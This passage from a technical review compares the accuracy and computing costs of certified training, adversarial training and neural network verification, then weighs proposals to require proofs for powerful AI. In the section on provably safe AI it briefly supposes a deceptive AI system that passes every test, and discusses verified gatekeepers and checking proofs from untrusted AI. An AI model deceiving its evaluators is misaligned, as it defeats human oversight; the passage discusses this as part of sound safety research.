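Xiao and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differ only in whether training included the stability loss, so comparing them comes close to isolating the second cost. Each table cell gives the value without the loss, then with it.

| Data and allowed change | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Provable accuracy |
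|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94 → 98.68% | 95.12 → 95.13% | 91.58 → 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 → 98.10% | 93.14 → 93.14% | 86.45 → 89.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33% | 91.64 → 92.05% | 77.99 → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12% | 51.58 → 49.92% | 45.53 → 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45% | 31.28 → 26.78% | 7.09 → 20.27% |

On MNIST at 0.1, the stability loss led to 26 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images but 275 more proofs, which is a good trade for anyone who needs proofs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it led to 352 more mistakes and only 40 more proofs, which is hard to justify except by the faster verification.

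At a perturbation size of 8/255, the network made 1,024 more mistakes than the control and yielded 1,318 more proofs of robustness, but it withstood fewer attacks. It may well be less robust than the control, although we know much more about it.

The ten-point drop in test accuracy at 8/255 depends on which intervals are used to compute the stability loss. When Xiao and colleagues used plain intervals instead of the tighter ones, test accuracy was 46.2% and provable accuracy was 18.9%. Test accuracy fell by less than half as much, with nearly the same number of proofs. At 2/255, however, plain intervals were worse on all three measures.

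The pairs also don't show how much sparsity lowers accuracy, because both networks in each pair are sparse. On MNIST at 0.1, L1 regularisation and the two kinds of pruning lowered test accuracy by 0.23 points, and adding the stability loss then lowered it by about the same amount.

### Ordinary, adversarial and certified training side by side

Xiao and colleagues used small networks, and larger ones classify photographs much better. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with over 10 million parameters, in many different ways. They gave the verifier MN-BaB up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares ordinary training, a strong form of adversarial training called EDAC, and the certified method MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP had the highest provable accuracy on colour photographs and was within 0.2 points of the best on MNIST.

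| Data and allowed change | Ordinary: test | Adversarial: test | Adversarial: under attack | Certified: test | Certified: under attack | Certified: provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 79.0% | 42.5% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
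| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 33.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |

On photographs, making a network's robustness provable lowers accuracy more than making the network robust. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training loses 2 points of test accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255, and certified training loses another 10. At 8/255, adversarial training loses 12 points and certified training another 25. On TinyImageNet, adversarial training loses 1 point and certified training another 11. The certified networks also withstand fewer attacks than the adversarially trained ones in every comparison. On MNIST, the two losses together are less than one point.

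In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) agrees that making a network verifiable still significantly reduces its ordinary accuracy, whereas making it robust to attacks reduces accuracy much less.

Mao and colleagues put the provable accuracy of the adversarially trained networks at about zero, because the verifier proved none of the first ten images within the time limit. Ten images are too few to establish this, since there would be a 6% chance of seeing none even if a quarter of all images were provable. Li and colleagues' figure of 1.5% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network suggests the true share is low. But adversarially trained networks can have higher provable accuracy. L1 regularisation alone let Xiao and colleagues prove 82% of MNIST images for a small one.

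Lipschitz-bounded networks don't fit directly into the table because their certificates cover changes up to a given Euclidean length. On CIFAR-10, a certificate for a radius of 108/255 covers all changes of up to about 1.95/255 per colour value. At that radius, one of Hu and colleagues' networks reached a provable accuracy of 54.9% using generated images, while MTL-IBP reached 64.4% at 2/255 without them. But the Euclidean certificate also covers some changes that MTL-IBP's does not, such as a change of 0.4 to a single colour value.

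On full ImageNet, Hu and colleagues compared their networks only with other Lipschitz-bounded ones, so their results don't show how much the Lipschitz bound reduces accuracy.

### How much depends on tuning

Certified training has many settings besides the weights, such as how much each loss counts and the number of passes over which the region widens. Most researchers tune these by hand and publish one result. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for the full set of best compromises between test accuracy and provable accuracy, called the Pareto front. A setting is on the front if no other setting is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

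Their search worked as follows:

1. Train a CNN7 network with one choice of settings and estimate its provable accuracy with fast, incomplete bounds.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next settings, for 100 training runs.
3. Repeat the search from three random starts and combine the fronts.
4. Run α,β-CROWN on networks from the combined front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

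Each cell in the next table gives test accuracy, then provable accuracy. For the new results, Kaulen and colleagues picked points on the front that compare well with the older results.

| Data and allowed change | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.6%, 57.1% | 76.3%, 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.9%, 63.6% | 80.2%, 64.4% |
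| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8%, 64.4% | 79.9%, 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5%, 35.3% | 51.0%, 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3%, 35.4% | 54.2%, 35.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.6%, 21.0% | 42.1%, 27.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0%, 27.7% | 39.8%, 30.7% |

SABR gained 11.5 points of test accuracy on TinyImageNet with the same type of network, more than the difference between SABR and MTL-IBP in the older results. CROWN-IBP, from 2019, gained almost nine points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the older methods' improvement to shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, a step that later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

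Tuning on the test images can also make results look better than they are. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings this way, a practice they call common but clearly problematic. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set, the results were worse on almost every comparison. They conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images. However, the validation set used a fifth of the training images, so the networks may have had fewer images to learn from, which would explain part of the drop.

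Luck also affects the reported results. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained each network three times and reported only the best run. SABR's provable accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across runs. With that much variation, the best of three runs will be about half a point above the average, which is more than the difference between most of the leading methods at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues trained each network once during the search, so lucky runs are also more likely to appear on their front. They treat differences from earlier results as meaningful only if they exceed half a point.

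### Verifiers, time limits and network size

The choice of verifier can reverse a ranking. Mao and colleagues checked the same CIFAR-10 networks with three verifiers, for input changes of up to 2/255.

| Training | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

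IBP looks best and MTL-IBP looks useless when the verifier uses interval bounds, but MTL-IBP performs best when the verifier uses branching. The choice of complete verifier made little difference in this comparison, since MN-BaB and OVAL gave different results on only 15 of 10,000 images.

Longer verification time limits mostly add computing time. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit for CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds to 100, the same networks stayed on the Pareto front. Total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give a factor of about six. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds.

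How much computation fits within a time limit also depends on the hardware. Kaulen and colleagues used Nvidia's H100 processors, which do far more work in 1,000 seconds than the smaller processors Mao and colleagues used. The hardware may therefore explain some of the improvement in provable accuracy, but it cannot explain the improvement in test accuracy.

Short time limits can still put larger networks at a disadvantage. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own test of five architectures, which used a limit of 300 seconds. A wide version of CNN7 did very well, but smaller networks also appeared on the front, and some of them might not have with a longer limit.

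Most researchers use the CNN7 architecture, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still does, and their results can't be compared with those for other architectures. Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained control classified 64.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 2/255, while an adversarially trained CNN7 classified about 89% correctly. That difference is larger than any loss of accuracy from provability at 2/255 in either study.

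### Time for training, verifying and running

Mao and colleagues estimate the compute for one training step as a multiple of that for an ordinary step. M is the total number of attack steps, including restarts. The times are for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 on a single Nvidia L4 processor.

| Training | Cost of one step | Training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | – | – |
| Adversarial (standard attack) | M + 1 | 7.8 hours | – |
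| IBP | 2 | 3.3 hours | 36 hours |
| CROWN-IBP | 4 | 7.5 hours | 53 hours |
| SABR | M + 2 | 6.7 hours | 44 hours |
| MTL-IBP | M + 2 | 10 hours | 75 hours |

The factor of 2 for IBP is plausible, since Deshmukh and colleagues also report that interval training took twice as long as ordinary training. The other measured times match the formulas only roughly. SABR, for example, should take longer than adversarial training with the same attack, but it was faster here.

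Certified training takes about as long as adversarial training, and plain interval training takes less than half as long. Making robustness provable therefore adds little training time for a network that has to be robust anyway. Verifying the MTL-IBP network took more than seven times as long as training it, but this ratio varies widely. On TinyImageNet, training took about 42 hours and verification took less than an hour and a half.

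Large input changes also require longer training, which the compute per step doesn't include. Mao and colleagues trained for 160 passes through the CIFAR-10 data for changes of up to 2/255, and 240 passes for changes of up to 8/255.

Tuning multiplies the compute required. Kaulen and colleagues used 300 runs for each method on each data set. At ten hours per run, that would take about 125 days on one L4, although they used faster processors.

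Xiao and colleagues say that using plain intervals for the stability loss adds little training time, but they give no measurements. On CIFAR-10, they saved time by applying the loss only in the last fifth of training.

None of these methods by itself makes the finished network slower to run. A network from certified training has the same layers and performs the same operations as an ordinary one. A design can still take more compute or time to run if it needs a larger network for the same accuracy, or if hardware handles it inefficiently.

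### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

The theorems about what interval bounds and tighter relaxations cannot prove apply to a single pass, so they don't cap the accuracy of a network that a verifier can prove robust by branching. This weakens the argument that making a network verifiable inherently reduces its accuracy, which relies partly on those theorems.

The lack of progress at large perturbations is stronger evidence. Xiao and colleagues list a 2018 result by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev with 54.2% test accuracy and 35.2% provable accuracy on CIFAR-10. MTL-IBP's figures at 8/255 are almost the same, at 54.3% and 35.4%, although the 2018 result allowed a slightly smaller change (7.65/255) and was tested on only 500 images. Kaulen and colleagues also find that progress has stalled at large perturbations, where older methods still contribute to the combined front.

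A better verifier would not help these networks much. At 8/255, attacks succeed on all but 36.0% of images for the MTL-IBP network, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.6 points to its provable accuracy. For the adversarially trained network, the limit on provable accuracy is 42.5%. Reaching it would be a gain of only 7 points over the MTL-IBP network's current provable accuracy, but the adversarially trained network also classifies 25 points more of the unaltered images correctly.

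Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared networks from six training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, the verifier could not prove any of the six networks correct and robust. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be about 766. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder, but the failures could also overlap because all six methods use interval bounds and the networks share an architecture and training data.

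Results are more encouraging for smaller perturbations. The 2018 result for changes of about 1.8/255 was 62.0% test accuracy and 52.2% provable accuracy. At 2/255, MTL-IBP now reaches 79.9% and 64.5%. Much of that progress came from constraining the network less. In Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, MTL-IBP training left 1.5% to 3.4% of ReLUs unstable, compared with 1.0% to 1.3% for IBP training, and test accuracy was 11 points higher. They found that methods with looser interval bounds consistently had higher provable accuracy at small perturbations, but there was no such clear pattern at large ones.

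De Palma's distillation method suggests that part of the accuracy lost in certified training comes from how the network learns. The method first trains a teacher adversarially, then trains a student with the same architecture, using a certified loss plus a penalty for differing from the teacher in the last hidden layer. The teacher sees the unaltered image, while the penalty accounts for how far the student's values could move when the image changes. De Palma reports significantly better trade-offs between accuracy and provable robustness, and the student is far easier to certify than its teacher. If provability alone caused the accuracy loss, a teacher that is hard to certify should not help. However, the method requires training two networks instead of one.

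Hu and colleagues found that extra data and scale help Lipschitz-bounded networks. But these usually help ordinary networks too, so provable networks can improve and still be less accurate than ordinary ones.

The evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on how much the input is allowed to change. For MNIST at 0.1, almost no accuracy is lost. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, tuning and better loss functions have recovered much of the lost accuracy and may recover more. At 8/255, interval-based training seems close to its limit, although nobody has shown that other kinds of training have the same limit.

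### The costs by mechanism

The rows below come from different tasks and baselines, so they give a sense of scale and not a ranking.

| Mechanism | Effect on accuracy | Computing cost | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | MNIST at 0.1: 99.2 → 99.0% | No training times reported | Provable accuracy rose from 19% to 89% |
| Stability loss | MNIST at 0.1: 98.9 → 98.7%; CIFAR-10 at 8/255: 50.7 → 40.5% | Reportedly small with plain intervals | Solving was 1.6 to 13 times faster |
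| Binary weights | CIFAR-10 at 2/255, small network: 61.1 → 46.6% | No training times reported | Verification was hundreds to thousands of times faster |
| Certified training (MTL-IBP) | CIFAR-10 at 2/255: 91.3 → 78.8% | Training similar to adversarial training; verification can take longer | Provable accuracy of 64.4% |
| Lipschitz bounds | 92.7% on CIFAR-10 with generated images; no matching ordinary network | Up to two billion parameters | One run gives a certificate |
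| Mixed-monotone design | Pendulum model: 99.3 → 98.7% of variance explained | Two runs per component for each query | Output bounds without a search |
| Learned explanations | ImageNet: 4.7 points lower | Training takes four to seven times as long | One run gives an explanation, but no proof |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Comparable ability only with far more computation | 100 to 1,000 times as much | Circuits are about 16 times smaller |
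| Decision tree as the controller | No loss when balancing a pole; 4% less reward for the running robot | Requires training a network first | Proofs in seconds for small control tasks |

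## What the assurance is worth and who would pay for it

A developer who accepts lower accuracy or more computation gets proofs in return. Each proof covers one property of one network over one region of inputs, and assumes a particular model of the computer's arithmetic. A proof's value depends on how much can still go wrong outside those limits.

### What a finished proof covers

One of Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks has a provable accuracy of 66.0%, which means the verifier completed proofs for 6,604 test images. These proofs don't cover any new photograph the network is given in use. If new photographs resemble the test set, about 66% of them should be provable too, but the user would have to run the verifier on each one to find out which, and a provably stable label could still be wrong.

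Allowing only small changes to each colour value also leaves out most of what happens to real cameras, such as rain, dirt on the lens or a new angle. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, is closer to a physical specification. The task is to verify whether a network that recognises objects indoors gives the same label when the camera moves. But the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, and a moving robot's camera shifts much further than that between two frames.

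Robustness can be the wrong requirement. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis computed the true state of the power grid whenever a small change in generation or load altered their network's classification. For changes above 1%, the switch from "safe" to "unsafe" was often correct, because the grid had crossed its real limit. A network that passed a robustness test for changes of that size would have misclassified those states.

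A proof also depends on the verifier, which is software with bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Specifications that come from the task

The ACAS Xu specifications are more useful than local robustness because they cover wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, and a violation would mean bad advice to an aircraft. Verification has become much faster since Katz and colleagues' experiments, and the 2026 competition allows only 116 seconds for each of its 186 queries. But six of the ten specifications each apply to only one of the 45 networks. None of the ten states that aircraft following the advice will stay apart, which also depends on how the aircraft respond and what advice comes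 next.

Power grids are a useful test case because the laws of physics determine the right answer. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis asked how much wind power their nine-node grid could take before a neural network stopped classifying it as safe. The true limit is 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity, but the dense network classified up to 97.4% as safe and the sparse one up to 99.1%. The solver had reached these values by choosing states with almost no load, in which another generator would have had to absorb the surplus. When the researchers restricted the inputs to states where generation equals load, the same networks' limits fell to 90.3% and 89.0%, slightly on the cautious side.

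For controllers, a proof can cover behaviour over unlimited time. One method uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state and positive at every other state. If V falls at every step from every state where V is below some constant c, the system can never leave that region and must settle at the target. For example, if a controller halves the distance x to the target at each step, V = x² falls to a quarter of its value each time. A safety certificate defines a set of states, and the verifier proves that every state in the set is safe and that the controller never moves the system out of the set. The 2026 competition includes such certificates for nine control tasks, with states described by two to six numbers.

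These proofs need a model of how the system moves. In the competition's benchmark on a small drone, the developers of α,β-CROWN replaced the equations of flight with a neural network trained to imitate them. As with any surrogate, the proof covers only the imitation unless someone bounds its error. Suppose the controller halves the distance to the target in the model, but the real drone can end up as much as 0.02 further away than predicted. From a distance of 0.01, it could move out to 0.025, so V would rise and the original proof would fail. From a distance of 1, it would still move in to at most 0.52. If a developer can prove that the error never exceeds 0.02, they can still guarantee that the drone ends up within about 0.04 of the target.

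### How large the verified networks are

The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks with 553 networks and 3,618 queries. Kaulen and colleagues list 25 benchmarks for 2025. The table shows the range of sizes. Where time limits differ between queries, it gives the average.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | about 27 s |
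| Filtering sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| Vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Randomly generated lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | about 10 min |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min |

The largest counts make verification look more scalable than it is. Some VGG16 queries change only one pixel, and many of the weights in the lattice networks are zero. The vision transformers are a better guide to modern architectures, but their developers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. These transformers classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

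α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. But that does not mean a verifier would succeed on 94% of the queries a company might have. The people who propose the benchmarks choose networks, regions and time limits that are neither hopeless nor trivial, and teams can tune their tools to the benchmarks.

Most developers of leading closed models do not publish parameter counts, but Moonshot AI reports about one trillion for Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 has and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the table. Language models also produce text one token at a time, so a specification about a whole answer has to cover many runs of the network.

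Verifiers are expanding to new types of network faster than to larger ones. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds support for graph networks, video classifiers and networks that read time series of varying length. On four-frame clips of handwritten digits, the tool proved seven of ten cases robust. It can also prove that a network keeps its decisions when its weights change slightly, as they do when a developer quantises it. For one layer of an MNIST network, it proved this for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The paper describes its experiments as feasibility demonstrations, and the tool does not yet handle attention or networks that generate text token by token.

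For networks too large to verify exactly, the tool gives a statistical guarantee. It samples inputs and constructs a set of outputs such that, with 99.9% confidence, a new input from the same distribution produces an output inside the set at least 99.9% of the time. This took about two minutes per query for a small object detector. A network processing 30 camera frames per second could still produce an output outside such a set about once every 33 seconds.

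### Should powerful AI come with a proof?

Some researchers want powerful AI systems to be designed from the start so that they can be verified. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only dependable way to control systems more capable than people. A deceptive system may pass every test, but it cannot produce a valid proof of a false theorem. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a short program can check it, so people could let an untrusted AI do the search. The paper also suggests that AI tools could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

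Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call this approach "guaranteed safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework needs a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The verifier can also prove a limit on the probability of harm, since few actions are entirely free of risk.

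Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs concern symbols, while the dangers people care about are in the physical world. Nobody has a model of human biology precise enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, and even a perfect model would need data on starting conditions that nobody can measure. Better AI would find proofs faster but would not supply that data.

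The drone example shows that a proof can fail because its model is inaccurate, but also that a bound on the model's error can preserve part of the guarantee. Engineers can estimate that bound for a drone in flight tests, but it is unclear what they would measure for the effect of a chatbot's advice on millions of people. Allowing probabilities helps when the uncertainty has known limits, but if the model omits the relevant danger, a probability calculated from it is no safer than a yes/no proof.

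The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put the idea into practice in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains why the agency dropped its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for this. Dalrymple expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

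Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* sets out the programme's revised plan of May 2026. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It still covers neural controllers, but much of the work now concerns proofs about what AI produces, such as software and chip designs.

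ARIA gives faster AI progress as its reason for cancelling the AI training, so this change does not show that guaranteed safe AI failed technically. But in the new plan, ARIA accepts an important part of the critics' argument. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people then have to examine carefully. The programme therefore also funds research on how people can write and check specifications, and how to settle disagreements over acceptable risk.

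Some evidence supports the proponents' claim that AI will make verification cheaper. Two researchers built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 queries in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers list no incorrect results for it. However, it draws on already published methods and still has to search through the same exponential number of cases.

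### Where a simple model is good enough

Rudin (2019) questions whether many high-stakes decisions need a neural network at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of previous arrests, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal history predicts rearrest about as well. Her general explanation is that when many models fit a data set about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

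If she is right about a particular task, the developer loses nothing by choosing the simple model, and the drawbacks of making a network verifiable don't matter. The argument is weaker for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or sample means little. Farooq and Iqbal's drone controllers fall between these cases because their trees relied on hand-designed features, which moved some of the complexity from the model to its inputs.

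The worst-case hardness of explaining decision trees matters little here, because a computer can try every possibility for a tree with a few rules. A readable model can still be unfair or wrong, but a judge or a defendant can see the rule and object to it.

### When a developer would accept a weaker model

Whether certified training is worth its loss of accuracy depends on the task. Training against small input changes lowers accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points on MNIST's handwritten digits and 12.5 on CIFAR-10's photographs. At those rates, a company that reads a million digits a year would make roughly 3,000 more mistakes. If each costs £1 to correct, it would pay £3,000 a year for proofs, which is affordable if forged or altered digits are a real problem. A company that sorts a million photographs would make roughly 125,000 more mistakes, and few customers would pay for that.

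Verification can also save money when it finds errors. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's solver found 1,152 misclassified inputs near the network's training examples. Retraining with these inputs included raised test accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, which more than made up for the accuracy lost to pruning.

The incentive is strongest where a company cannot sell its product without approval. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, gave the competition three networks that estimate how long a component will last. The company states that certification authorities will not approve safety-critical uses of machine learning without high-assurance verification methods. In 2023, it also wrote a report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on formal methods for machine learning. The report suggests that the regulator takes such evidence seriously, but it does not show that a proof alone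 would be enough for approval.

The specifications for the Collins networks include rules that an engineer might want. Some require the predicted lifetime to lie within a stated range under stated conditions, and others require the output to change in the expected direction when sensor readings change. Tumlin and colleagues tested 62 queries about these networks, found counterexamples for 47, proved 10 and left 5 unresolved. The counterexamples may be worth more to a manufacturer than the proofs, because they let it correct the network before a regulator or an airline finds the same faults.

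Medical regulation gives developers less reason to seek proofs. Most AI-based devices in the United States reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration expects evidence of performance, usually from tests on patient data, but does not require a formal proof. Exact proofs are also infeasible for many of these products. Tumlin and colleagues use only the statistical guarantee for networks that outline the lungs in X-ray images, because exact verification does not scale to so many inputs and outputs.

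Developers of frontier language models have even less reason to accept a weaker model, because they sell general ability. If only one company took on the extra computing that weight-sparse transformers need, it would fall behind its competitors and still have no proofs about its models. A rule that applied to all developers would remove that disadvantage, but ARIA no longer expects timely international agreement on one.

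### Small verified parts around a large model

A developer can leave a large model unverified and prove something about a small component that limits what the model can do. For example, one of the sentence filters in the 2026 competition recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, which matters because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. The developers reword each question in many ways, use a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains all these lists. The verifier then proves that a network with 128 hidden neurons recognises every point in the box. If ordinary code sends a fixed, truthful reply whenever the network recognises the question, the chatbot cannot lie in response to any version that falls inside the box.

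The guarantee is incomplete because the language model that produces the numbers is unverified and a new wording may fall outside the box. A larger box covers more wordings, but it may also include sentences with a different meaning, which the filter would then provably misclassify.

A component between a model and a machine is easier to specify. Suppose a large model proposes settings for a power grid, and a small verified network must approve them before they take effect. The guarantee holds whatever the large model proposes, as long as that model cannot bypass the check. This works because a few measurements determine whether the grid is safe. A conventional simulation could do the same check, but Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis report that networks can be several orders of magnitude faster.

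No such list of measurements determines whether advice is harmful, so a small component cannot check for harm in the same way. A filter could block particular phrases or topics with certainty, but advice can be harmful without containing any of them.

For software, the checked component can be the product itself. An AI writes a program together with a proof that it meets its specification, and a small trusted program checks the proof. Nobody then has to verify or trust the AI. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these connections used to run on dedicated wires and now use the internet. He notes that DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed a decade ago that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure, and he expects AI to make formal verification faster and cheaper.

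This is the most promising middle course because it does not require proofs about a large network, and only the checked program might lose speed or ability. It still depends on the specification. If an attacker had stolen an operator's password, a firewall that provably accepts only correctly formed commands from authorised senders would pass on a correctly formed command to shut down a power station.
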